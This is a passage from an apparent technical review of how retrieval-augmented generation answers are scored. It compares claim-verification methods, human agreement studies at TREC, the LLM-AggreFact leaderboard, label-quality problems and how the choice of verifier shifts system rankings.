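The single prompt's lead over pairwise entailment is far too large to be chance. However, "fully correct" is a harsh standard for a metric that produces long lists, because one wrong entry makes the whole output count as wrong. If the graph listed 20 statements per case and the single prompt listed 5, these results would correspond to about 96.4% and 97.5% correct per statement, which are nearly the same. These lengths are only illustrative, but the single prompt does give coarser results. The graph also comes last on label match rate, which doesn't penalize long lists in this way, so the ranking is probably right even if the table exaggerates the gap.

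The human and label-based verdicts agreed on 81.3% of outputs. In the rest, either the score was acceptable but the lists contained errors, or the reverse.

Dejl and colleagues dropped the graph after these tests and used the other two metrics to score the five models on 500 questions from a Reddit forum. On both metrics, gpt-oss-120b ranked first and Qwen 2.5 72B last. But gpt-oss-120b scored 0.71 with question answering and 0.83 with the single prompt, so whether it meets a requirement of 0.8 depends on the metric.

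### Preferences between two answers

Ru and colleagues tested RAGChecker against human preferences. Annotators saw two systems' answers to the same question and rated one against the other on five options, from "significantly better" to "significantly worse", separately for correctness, completeness and overall quality. The eight systems form 28 pairs. Annotators compared each pair on one question from each of ten subject areas, which gave 280 comparisons, and two annotators judged each comparison.

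The metric's verdict on a pair is the difference between its scores for the two answers. The table shows how closely this difference follows the human preference. The first number in each cell is the Pearson correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, and the second is the Spearman correlation, which uses only their order:

| | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
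| RAGChecker | 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.61 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.48 / 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.43 / 0.43 |
| One annotator with the other | 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.69 |

RAGChecker comes fairly close to the human figures, especially on overall quality. Ru and colleagues treat the agreement between annotators as an upper bound, but a metric could exceed it. Each annotator's choices contain some noise, so a metric without noise of its own could match one annotator more closely than a second annotator does. If the two annotators' errors are independent, a perfect metric could reach a correlation of about 0.85 where the human correlation is 0.72. Metrics therefore have more room for improvement than the last row shows.

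The embedding-similarity baseline comes from RAGAS, another evaluation toolkit. It compares the whole answer with the reference answer using a 2022 embedding model, with no entailment check. Its rank correlation on completeness is still slightly higher than RAGChecker's, but with 280 pairs, the 95% range for either figure is about ±0.07, so the result is best treated as a tie. Even a tie counts somewhat against the claim that measuring completeness requires an entailment check. The baseline may have done well because the two answers in many pairs differed greatly in how much they covered, which a rough measure of shared content can detect. RAGChecker has a clearer lead on correctness, at least in the Pearson correlation, which is expected if similarity overlooks wrong details.

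The comparison supports RAGChecker as a whole, but it cannot show how much the entailment check contributes apart from splitting the answer into claims. Testing a version that kept the claims but replaced the check with a similarity threshold would have helped separate the two effects.

Comparing two answers to the same question was a good choice, though, as a study with only one system illustrates. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) scored one system's answers to 96 French questions about a telecommunications business. Two evaluators graded the answers from 1 to 5, and their grades had a correlation of 0.85. RAGChecker's recall followed the human grades very closely. But so did its *claim recall*, with a correlation of nearly 0.7, even though that metric doesn't use the system's answer and only checks whether the retrieved passages entail the claims in the reference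 answer.

Brabant suspects that claim recall partly measures how easy a question is. A metric that measured only this would correlate with human grades, because easy questions get better answers, but it would give every system the same score. If a test covers only one system, this correlation can't distinguish such a metric from a useful one. Testing the metric against preferences between two answers to the same question removes this problem.

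### System rankings at TREC

The largest comparisons with human assessors come from TREC. In 2024, Pradeep and colleagues compared AutoNuggetizer with assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), using 56 questions and 45 *runs*, where a run is one system's set of answers to all the questions. The assessors edited nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted for 36 questions and wrote the nuggets themselves for the other 20. They then marked which nuggets each answer contained, without seeing the model's labels.

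*Kendall's tau* measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When GPT-4o both wrote the nuggets and checked the answers, its ranking of the runs had a tau of 0.887 with the human ranking on the 36 questions, so about 94% of pairs of runs were in the same order. On the 20 questions with fully human nuggets, tau was 0.727. Some of that drop comes from having fewer questions, since tau also fell to 0.826 when Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the 36.

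Agreement on individual questions was much weaker. When the runs are ranked separately for each question, tau averages only 0.490 over the 36 questions, so about a quarter of the pairs of runs are in the wrong order. Averaging a run's scores across questions partly cancels the errors, but the score for a single answer keeps its full error. Pradeep and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking systems but consider it inadequate for debugging individual answers.

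They also measured the effect of automating only the check, with GPT-4o and the assessors judging the same answers against the same human-edited nuggets. The average tau per question rose from 0.490 to 0.662, and about 83% of pairs were in the right order. This is the best evidence about the entailment check in any of these whole-answer tests, because the only difference was who decided whether an answer contained the nuggets.

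### Was the automatic check stricter?

In 2024 it was, at least when only full support counts. The table gives the share of nugget labels of each kind:

| Nuggets | Who checked | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by people | Assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| Edited by people | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |
| Written by people | Assessors | 33.6% | 3.5% | 62.9% |
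| Written by people | GPT-4o | 24.6% | 17.6% | 57.8% |

GPT-4o chose both full support and no support less often than the assessors did, and it chose the middle label, partial support, three to five times as often. If partial support earned half credit, the totals would be almost the same, at 39% for the assessors and 37% for GPT-4o on the edited nuggets, and 35% and 33% on the others. Much of GPT-4o's strictness therefore comes from giving partial support no credit.

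Pradeep and colleagues also report how often GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, which is enough to estimate GPT-4o's error rates. For the edited nuggets, both chose full support in 23.8% of cases. GPT-4o therefore had a true acceptance rate of about 67% (23.8 out of 35.6) and a false acceptance rate of about 5%. The estimates for the other nuggets are 66% and 4%. These rates are calculated as if the assessor were always right. Only one assessor labelled each question, and a second might have agreed with GPT-4o on some of its apparent errors.

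A year later the direction reversed, and GPT-4.1 gave higher scores than the assessors did to all 20 runs that both scored. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 track, for which the organizers replaced short queries with requests of several sentences and used GPT-4.1 for the check. Assessors and GPT-4.1 scored the runs on 22 requests with the same human-edited nuggets, and the average score was 0.34 with GPT-4.1 and 0.25 with the assessors. Even if GPT-4.1 accepted every nugget that the assessors accepted, it must also have accepted at least about 12% of the nuggets that the assessors did not accept.

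The model, questions and systems all changed at once, so it is impossible to say what caused the reversal. But the reversal does show that reusing old error rates is risky. Correcting the 2025 average with the 2024 rates would raise it from 0.34 to about 0.47, nearly twice the human figure.

The ranking changed less than the scores did. In the rounded scores published by Upadhyay and colleagues, 14 of the 190 pairs of runs changed order, which gives a tau of about 0.84. The increases ranged from 0.03 to 0.16, so GPT-4.1 was more lenient with some systems than with others. Five runs overtook one that people had ranked ninth, which gained only 0.04.

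Agreement was lower in RAGTIME, another 2025 TREC track, in which systems wrote reports from news articles in four languages. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) used nuggets that assessors had written without help from a language model. An automatic scorer based on Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, checked the reports for these nuggets. Its ranking of the runs by nugget coverage had a tau of 0.549 with the human ranking. A version of tau that allows for swaps between runs with similar scores was even lower, at 0.417, so near-ties do not explain the disagreement. For most runs, the automatic coverage score was also two to three times the human one.

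But in RAGTIME a nugget counts only if the cited documents also support the sentence that contains it. The assessors were much stricter about citations than the automatic scorer, which lowered the human coverage scores. An assignment error also left about a third of the citation judgments to GPT-5 mini instead of the assessors. The result is therefore a reason for caution about automatic coverage scores in general, but a poor measure of how well Llama 3 70B recognizes nuggets.

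### Separate checks or a single prompt

Pairwise entailment came last in the tests by Dejl and colleagues, and a single prompt did well. But LongRecall, which also checks short statements separately, beat a single prompt in every comparison by Ardestani and colleagues. These results are compatible because the two studies used different separate checks and different single prompts. Pairwise entailment probably did badly because it compares so many statements out of context. The model and output format probably explain the poor results of the single prompt that LongRecall beat.

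Dejl and colleagues blame the loss of context, which is a plausible cause and fits the results of their question-answering version. That version also compares short texts, but the model has the question as context for the two answers. Loss of context cannot be the only cause, however, because LongRecall's verifier also lacks the surrounding text, although its longer facts and joint prompts provide somewhat more context.

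The number of comparisons may matter just as much. Unlike LongRecall, the graph has no filter to limit false matches. If a response has 20 statements and omits 10 source statements, 200 pairs could produce a false match. If the verifier wrongly accepts just 0.2% of these pairs, and its errors are independent, about a third of such responses will have at least one omitted fact marked as covered. The question-answering version also makes far fewer comparisons than the graph, so its better results support this explanation as much as the one about context. The two explanations predict different errors. Extra comparisons mostly produce false matches, while missing context can also lead the verifier to reject facts that the response covers.

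Differences between the judging models cannot explain the graph's poor results, because it lost with all five, including Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger relative of the verifier that did best in LongRecall. But the choice of model may well explain why the single prompt did badly in LongRecall. That test used only Gemini 1.5 Flash, and of the two better metrics in the tests by Dejl and colleagues, the single prompt depended more on the model. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which evaluates systems that summarize research, likewise found that nugget coverage was the score most sensitive to the choice among three judging models. However, it compared only five systems, too few for even a correlation of 0.85 to be statistically significant.

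The two studies also asked their judges for different outputs. LongRecall's single-prompt judge had to name the matching statements, which made self-mapping possible. The single-prompt judge used by Dejl and colleagues only had to list which facts were covered and which were missing, so it could not make that mistake. A judge that correctly marked a fact as covered but pointed to the wrong sentence would also lose marks in LongRecall but not in the other study.

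An experiment with all the text in one prompt helps to separate splitting from isolation. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and varied only the instructions. On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, half of the candidates were exact copies of the reference and the other half contained only the first half of the short answers. The models had to tell complete candidates from partial ones, with the following accuracy:

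| Instruction | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate into claims | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Judge the candidate as a whole | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Split the reference into claims | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Split both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Splitting the reference was by far the best method, though it used 28 to 29% more tokens than judging the candidate as a whole. Splitting the candidate was the worst, because listing the facts in an answer does not show which facts are missing. So checking reference facts one by one can help a great deal if the model can see the whole answer. Dejl and colleagues' single prompt is close to this method, since it also has the model list the covered and missing facts. Their test in effect compared two ways of checking individual facts, and the one that gave the model more context did better.

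The ASQA labels favour splitting the reference, because each partial candidate was constructed to lack half of the reference's answers. Zhang also labelled 60 cases by hand, using a looser standard of completeness. On these, every model tested did slightly better when the candidate was split than when it was judged as a whole, which reversed the order in the table. The prompt that split the reference also marked most of a set of machine-written answers as incomplete, although they were supposed to be complete. Nobody had verified that they were, so some of these verdicts may be right. But this method could be much too strict for an evaluator who wants to know whether an answer is good enough, rather than whether it contains every detail of the reference.

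## Tests of the verifiers on labelled claims

Researchers also test verifiers separately from the rest of the metric. They give the verifier a document and a claim, ask whether the document supports the claim, and compare the decision with a human label. The document is the premise, as in a precision metric.

### Balanced accuracy and macro F1

Plain accuracy is misleading when most claims have the same label. If 90% of the claims are supported, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time. Many of these tests therefore use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. With $s$ and $f$ for the true and false acceptance rates, as before,

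$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{s + (1-f)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s-f}{2}$$

A verifier that accepts everything or guesses gets a balanced accuracy of 50%. The formula also connects these tests to recall metrics, because $s-f$ determines how much a true gap between two systems shrinks in the reported scores. A balanced accuracy of 79.5% means that $s-f$ is 0.59, so a true gap of 10 points would shrink to about 6 if the same rates applied to both systems.

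The other common measure is *macro F1*. It treats "supported" and "unsupported" in turn as the class to find, computes F1 for each, and averages the two. Unlike balanced accuracy, it depends on the proportion of claims with each label. The lenient verifier from the earlier examples, with $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.28$, always has a balanced accuracy of 0.835. Its macro F1 is 0.83 if half of the claims are supported, but 0.63 if only a tenth are. Macro F1 scores from different test sets are therefore hard to compare.

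### The LLM-AggreFact collection

The best-known test set of this kind is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven existing datasets. Each item consists of a source text, a claim and a yes-or-no label from human annotators. The maintainers explain in LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* that verifiers take the test without tuning their thresholds for each dataset. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give the size of each dataset and the results of the six published systems with the highest averages in November 2026:

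| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Claims | Supported | Balanced accuracy of the six leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers written from retrieved text | 16,371 | 92% | 87.0–90.5% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to specialists' questions | 3,702 | 80% | 59.0–60.6% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 59% | 82.7–89.2% |
| REVEAL | Steps in chains of reasoning | 1,710 | 23% | 88.6–91.6% |
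| FactCheck-GPT | Chatbot answers | 1,566 | 24% | 77.0–80.8% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 73% | 71.4–78.6% |
| TofuEval, meetings | Summaries | 772 | 81% | 79.7–83.7% |
| TofuEval, interviews | Summaries | 726 | 76% | 72.4–75.3% |
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of news articles | 558 | 90% | 63.9–67.8% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 51% | 75.5–78.6% |
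| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and their sources | 358 | 31% | 82.7–87.1% |

The headline score is the plain average of the balanced accuracies on the eleven datasets. More than half of the claims come from RAGTruth, but it counts no more than WiCE, so a WiCE claim has on average about 46 times the weight of a RAGTruth claim. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports that one set of decisions scored 73.3% when averaged over datasets and 79.3% when all the claims were pooled.

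### The best verifiers of 2026

On 15 November 2026, the five highest published averages ranged from 78.5 to 79.5%. The top system was nimble-v4-max, which has 27 billion parameters. All five were *decision models*, which choose from a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each without writing any text. Jev, the fast classifier from the rubric tests, is one of them.

Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, report 79.51% for their own system, which combines the verdicts of three models. The leader's exact average is 79.45%. One more mistake on the 57 unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN would lower a system's overall average by 0.08 points, which is more than the 0.06-point gap between the two. Hobbs and Hinson accept that the two systems are indistinguishable and give a 95% interval of 78.5 to 80.5% for their own score. They note that the test labels are public, so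 any of these models may have seen them in training.

Progress has been slow by this measure. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained for the task, led in 2024, and *ThinknCheck* (2026) gives that model's score as 77.4%. The best systems now score about two points higher.

Large general-purpose models are not clearly better than the decision models. Do Rosario and Atef gave Jev and GPT-6 Astra the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development set. Jev scored 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.6 to 4.5 points. At the list prices of September 2026, a thousand claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra. The price difference matters for metrics that make thousands of comparisons per answer. At those rates, checking the 5,940 relations in the earlier example of a comprehensiveness graph would cost about 28 cents with Jev and $53 with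 Astra, although short statements would cost less to check than these documents.

However, Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14.1%, a difference too large to be chance. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports an even bigger difference between models judging whole responses from RAGTruth. Perplexity's decision model and GPT-6 Sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%, but the decision model accepted 96.8% of the sound responses and 31.5% of those with hallucinations, while GPT-6 Sol accepted 71.2% and 5.9%. Verifiers with equal balanced accuracy can therefore give the same system very different scores.

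A verifier with a good average can also do worse on some kinds of text. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a test of a small MiniCheck model on 120 RAGTruth responses. The model scored a randomly chosen sound response above a randomly chosen faulty one with probability 0.95 for question answering, but only 0.71 and 0.72 for the dataset's other two tasks. Guessing would give 0.5.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

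The leading systems all score about 60% on ExpertQA, which is little better than guessing. Either the claims are extremely hard or many of the labels are unreliable. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels in 1,749 claims sampled from fourteen datasets, the eleven in LLM-AggreFact and three others. They had first removed claims that nobody could check in isolation, such as "This is not considered overpopulation."

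Reviewing every claim by hand would have taken too long, so they used language models to find the suspicious ones:

1. Four models judged each claim and explained their verdicts. In 40% of cases, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Three language-model judges checked whether the dissenting explanations were complete, coherent and justified. Only 344 claims had an explanation that passed all three checks.
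3. Two people examined each of the 344 claims along with the model's reasoning, which took about four minutes per claim.

They found that 117 labels were wrong, 159 claims were ambiguous, and the model was mistaken on the other 68. Wrong labels made up 6.7% of the sample and ambiguous claims 9.1%. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% to the full datasets, because they had filtered and balanced the sample and had not reviewed every claim.

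The "unsupported" labels were the less reliable ones. Cleaning reduced the number of unsupported claims in the sample from 50 to 29 for ExpertQA and from 47 to 21 for AggreFact-CNN. GauntletScore has its widest lead on AggreFact-CNN, with 76.5% against 70.1% for the next best system. That lead depends on 57 unsupported labels, and if they are no more reliable than the ones Seo and colleagues sampled, many of them are wrong or debatable.

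Incomplete or indirect information in the document accounted for 38% of the ambiguous cases, unclear wording for 30%, background knowledge for 20% and numerical precision for 10%. In one news example, the verdict depends on knowing that "United" and "Red Devils" are the same football club. The "Il Maestro" and Fellini example has the same problem, and more careful labelling won't remove it unless the guidelines specify what background knowledge to assume.

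Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking. The table gives macro F1 for six of the nine systems in the comparison, with each system's rank in brackets:

| Verifier | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) |
| R1-distilled Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) |
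| R1-distilled Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) |

Some of this change may come from the method. Seo and colleagues reviewed a claim only if at least one of four language models had disagreed with its label, so cleaning the labels mostly reduces the errors counted against language models and verifiers that resemble them. A wrong label stayed if all four models agreed with it. The ranking leaves out these four models but includes close relatives, such as o1, a relative of o3-mini. The reviewers also saw the model's argument before deciding, which may have persuaded them.

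On the 159 ambiguous claims, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4 against the original labels, while random guessing would get well over 40. Seo and colleagues suspect that the datasets have different conventions for ambiguous cases. But inconsistent labels alone would push a verifier's score towards chance, and 9.4 is far below that. Such a low score would be expected if o1 usually agrees with the models whose disagreement with the labels put these claims in the set. MiniCheck's fall is therefore weaker evidence against it than it looks, and MiniCheck is only half a point behind fourth place. The cleaning still shows that the effect of label problems on scores can be larger than the differences between leading verifiers.

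Expert labels can also be wrong. In *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026), specialists with PhD-level knowledge labelled claims from long research reports, including a hidden set with known answers. Working alone, they got only 60.8% of the hidden set right. Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which a verifier that disagreed with a label had to submit evidence and an auditor settled the dispute. DeepFact's benchmark keeps its labels open to revision in this way. That seems sensible, though a verifier that wins many disputes will shape the labels that later verifiers are tested against.

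### Claims that need several steps

Small trained verifiers do well when one passage settles the question, and much worse when they have to combine several pieces of information. Seo and colleagues compared them with o1, which received nine worked examples in its prompt. SciFact has scientific claims, Hover has claims that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and CoverBench includes financial tables and structured data. The scores are macro F1 on the cleaned labels:

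| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | Hover | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with examples | 85.4 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary entailment training | 80.8 | 86.5 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| ClearCheck (the same with added multi-step data) | 81.1 | 87.5 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

MiniCheck trails o1 by about 3 points on each of the first two groups, but by 10 on Hover and 16 on CoverBench. Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck on 25,200 additional claims to close this gap. To make each claim, a language model took a fact from a Wikipedia page, wrote a question about it and answered that question from another page. After several rounds, it combined the facts into one claim. Changing a detail or removing some of the pages produced unsupported versions. ClearCheck closed over half of MiniCheck's gap with o1 on Hover and nearly half on CoverBench.

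For recall, a verifier must handle reference facts that follow only from two generated facts together, such as the director and the year of Inception. A verifier that performs like MiniCheck might check single candidates reliably but still misjudge the combination. The training claims with missing pages should help here too, because a model trained on them learns to reject a combination when one part is absent.

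Training a model to reason can help even when the model is very small. *ThinknCheck* describes a one-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict and scores 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 57.5% for a version trained without the reasoning. But the benefit seems to depend heavily on the model. Reasoning made no difference to ClearCheck's results, and raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort added only 0.3 points in the test by Do Rosario and Atef.

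### NLI classifiers and prompted models

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* reports the clearest failure of an NLI classifier in recent tests. It compared a DeBERTa classifier with three small language models, all of which received the five most relevant sentences for each claim. On SciFact, the classifier's accuracy was 0.743 and the language models scored between 0.70 and 0.78. On CliniFact, a set of clinical research claims, the classifier scored only 0.270, while the language models scored between 0.79 and 0.84.

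Every SciFact claim in the study is either supported or contradicted, whereas CliniFact has no contradicted claims, and about two thirds of its claims lack enough evidence. The classifier correctly labelled only 47 of these 1,025 neutral claims. It labelled 447 as supported and 531 as contradicted.

The rule for combining the five sentences explains much of this. For each sentence, the classifier gives probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutrality. The program adds up the entailment probabilities, weighted by the relevance of each sentence, to get $S_{\text{ent}}$, and does the same for contradiction to get $S_{\text{con}}$. It then computes

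$$P_{\text{ent}} = \frac{S_{\text{ent}}}{S_{\text{ent}} + S_{\text{con}}}$$

and answers "Support" if this is at least 0.52 and "Contradict" if it is at most 0.48. The neutral probability does not appear in the formula, so "Not Enough Evidence" is possible only in the narrow band between the two thresholds.

In one CliniFact example, the correct label is "Not Enough Evidence" and 97% of the weighted probability is neutral. Of the remaining 3%, entailment gets about 1.65 percentage points and contradiction about 1.35. The rule gives

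$$P_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1.65}{1.65 + 1.35} = 0.55$$

and the program answers "Support". The classifier had in effect given the right answer, and the rule discarded it. A metric that required an entailment probability of, say, 0.5 would have rejected the claim easily.

The rule leaves neutrality out of the average because, when only one of five sentences supports a claim, the four irrelevant ones would otherwise hide that support. But the study chose the rule and its threshold on 166 SciFact claims, none of them neutral, so the tuning did not penalize false support for neutral claims. For 61.5% of the neutral claims that the program misclassified, it had assigned over 90% of the probability to neutral. Labelling those claims neutral would have raised the share of neutral claims it recognized from 5% to about 63%.

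Some errors would remain. Another CliniFact claim is labelled "Support", but the classifier gave neutral a probability of 96%. All three language models got this claim right, but they read the five sentences together, while the classifier saw one at a time. The study therefore does not isolate the effect of the type of verifier.

A recall metric needs only to know whether a claim is supported. The study's counts show how often each verifier accepted supported and neutral claims:

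| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Neutral claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier with this rule | 68% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 3% |

Qwen3 has the best macro F1 over all three labels, partly because it is good at identifying contradictions. Llama 3.1 has the largest difference between the two columns, so it may well be the better choice for recall.

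In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) compared answers with retrieved documents using bart-large-mnli, a common NLI classifier. It gave a contradiction probability of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated texts, so they use only its entailment probability. This flaw is harmless in a recall metric that treats neutral and contradicted pairs alike, but a user could not rely on such a classifier to distinguish reference facts an answer gets wrong from those it omits.

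The high contradiction scores that bart-large-mnli gives unrelated text would also break a scoring rule that subtracts contradiction from entailment. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses such a rule with a DeBERTa classifier. A claim's score is its highest entailment probability against any chunk of the source, minus its highest contradiction probability against any chunk. A neutral claim has low values for both, so it scores near zero and counts as unsupported. With bart-large-mnli, some unrelated chunk would probably give a contradiction probability of 0.99, so even a well-supported claim would score near zero. With DeBERTa, the system beat small language-model judges on three of four benchmarks, although it checked individual claims while the judges assessed whole responses.

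Language models and classifiers can rank the same systems very differently when used as verifiers. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, scored six systems that explain product recommendations, once with Llama 3.1 8B and once with a DeBERTa classifier. On mobile phone products, the two verifiers put 14 of the 15 pairs of systems in opposite orders for precision, but only 4 for recall. Kabongo and Guigue attribute the disparity to context, since the language model compared each statement with a whole explanation and the classifier compared pairs of statements. They had no human labels to show which ranking was closer to the truth.

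The little evidence comparing the two types of verifier on the same job shows no difference in accuracy. Rashno and Zulkernine (2026), in *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation*, tested a DeBERTa classifier and a prompted multimodal model on 56 pairs of claims and evidence. Each agreed with the human labels on 84% of them, and they kept the classifier because it was cheaper to run. With so few pairs, either figure could be off by about 10 points, and the two verifiers may have been wrong on entirely different pairs.

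### Neutral pairs and the decision to discard

The wrong candidates from a similarity filter, such as "Christopher Nolan is a filmmaker", are usually on the right topic but neither entail nor contradict the claim being checked. Most of the alignments that a recall metric should discard are therefore neutral pairs, so distinguishing neutral from entailment matters most. A metric that discarded only contradictions would keep nearly all of these wrong alignments.

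Yes-or-no benchmarks can hide a verifier's weakness in telling neutral claims from supported ones, because they put neutral and contradicted claims in one class. Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of contradicted claims and 20% of neutral ones. Its false acceptance rate is 11% on a benchmark where half of the unsupported claims are neutral and half are contradicted, but about 19% in a recall metric where 95% of the wrong candidates are neutral. GLM-4.7 had a similar weakness on court decisions.

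The premises also differ in length. One of the models inside GauntletScore had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% on source texts under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more, so short generated facts may be easier to judge than these documents. But a filter selects the candidates that look most like the reference fact, which makes the wrong ones harder to reject. The most informative test would use pairs selected by the metric's own filter and label neutral and contradicted pairs separately.

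## How scores and rankings change when the verifier changes

An evaluator who replaces one verifier with another of the same balanced accuracy may still get different scores for the same answers, and sometimes a different ranking. Godbole and Jia measured how often this happens with precision scores. They used LLM-AggreFact's development set and split its largest part, RAGTruth, into four, for a total of 14 datasets. They tested five verifiers from 2024: two prompted models (GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and three smaller models specialized in checking claims (Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and the MiniCheck versions of Flan-T5 and RoBERTa). Twelve of the datasets identify the system or model that produced each claim, so Godbole and Jia could compare the error rate a verifier gave each system with the rate in the human labels.

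### Equal accuracy, different rejections

GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck had almost the same average balanced accuracy, at 76.9% and 76.7%. Among the claims that at least one of them rejected, Godbole and Jia found that the share that both rejected was below 50% on five datasets and below 65% on nine. Someone reading the rejected claims to find a system's errors would therefore see quite different lists depending on the verifier.

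Verifiers overlap little in the claims they reject partly because few claims are unsupported. Suppose two verifiers each accept 30% of unsupported claims and reject 8% of supported ones, and their errors are independent. If half of all claims are unsupported, both verifiers reject 47% of the claims that at least one of them rejects. If only a tenth are unsupported, the figure drops to 24%, because most of the rejected claims are then supported ones that only one verifier rejected. This fits the results, where overlap was lower on the datasets with few unsupported claims.

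The two verifiers also differed in strictness. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck accepted 53% and rejected 67%. Their balanced accuracies were still close, at 60.8% for GPT-4 Turbo and 60.0% for Bespoke-MiniCheck. On FactCheck-GPT, both verifiers were better at rejecting unsupported claims than at accepting supported ones, by 26 percentage points for Bespoke-MiniCheck and 11 for GPT-4 Turbo.

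Choosing between newer models is no easier. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested ten judges on the same evidence, and none was best on all three datasets. Of the three Qwen models, the largest did best on one dataset and worst on another.

### Misjudging the room for improvement

People who build a benchmark want to know how much room it leaves for better systems. Godbole and Jia measured this room as the lowest error rate of any system in a dataset. The table gives the results for TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of interview summaries on which two verifiers had nearly equal balanced accuracy:

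| | Human labels | GPT-4 Turbo | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | – | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| Lowest error rate, single claims | 18.6% | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Lowest error rate, whole summaries | 37.5% | 19.2% | 58.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, which makes the benchmark look almost solved. MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimated it by 11.2 points, so that even the best system seems to get nearly a third of its claims wrong.

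The two verifiers err in opposite directions because they accept claims at different rates. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 59% of the unsupported claims in this dataset and rejected only 4% of the supported ones, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa accepted 37% and rejected 25%. About four fifths of the claims were supported, so MiniCheck-RoBERTa wrongly rejected far more claims than it wrongly accepted.

The errors grew to 18.3 points too low and 21.2 points too high when the unit was a whole summary. A summary counts as unsupported if any of its claims is, so a strict verifier fails a good summary if it wrongly rejects even one claim. If it wrongly rejects a quarter of supported claims, independently, it fails 58% of error-free summaries with three claims. Many bad summaries contain only one unsupported claim, so a lenient verifier passes them if it misses that claim.

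### Which systems change places

Godbole and Jia also compared pairs of systems on the eight datasets with at least six systems. For each pair, they tested whether the systems' error rates differed significantly according to the human labels, then ran the same test on the verifier's decisions. They counted a pair as misjudged if only one test found a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of pairs on average. They report an average of 20% for Bespoke-MiniCheck, though their figures for the eight datasets average nearer 23%.

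In most of these misjudgements, the verifier finds a difference that the labels do not establish or misses one that they do, rather than reversing one. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 24 of 93 pairs, 14 in the first way and 10 in the second. The paper states that no verifier reversed a significant difference, but its detailed results show one reversal, by MiniCheck-RoBERTa on RAGTruth's web questions. The pair must be Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, judging by the error rates. People found 3.6% of Llama's claims and 8.4% of Mistral's unsupported, while the verifier rejected 32.3% and 26.2%.

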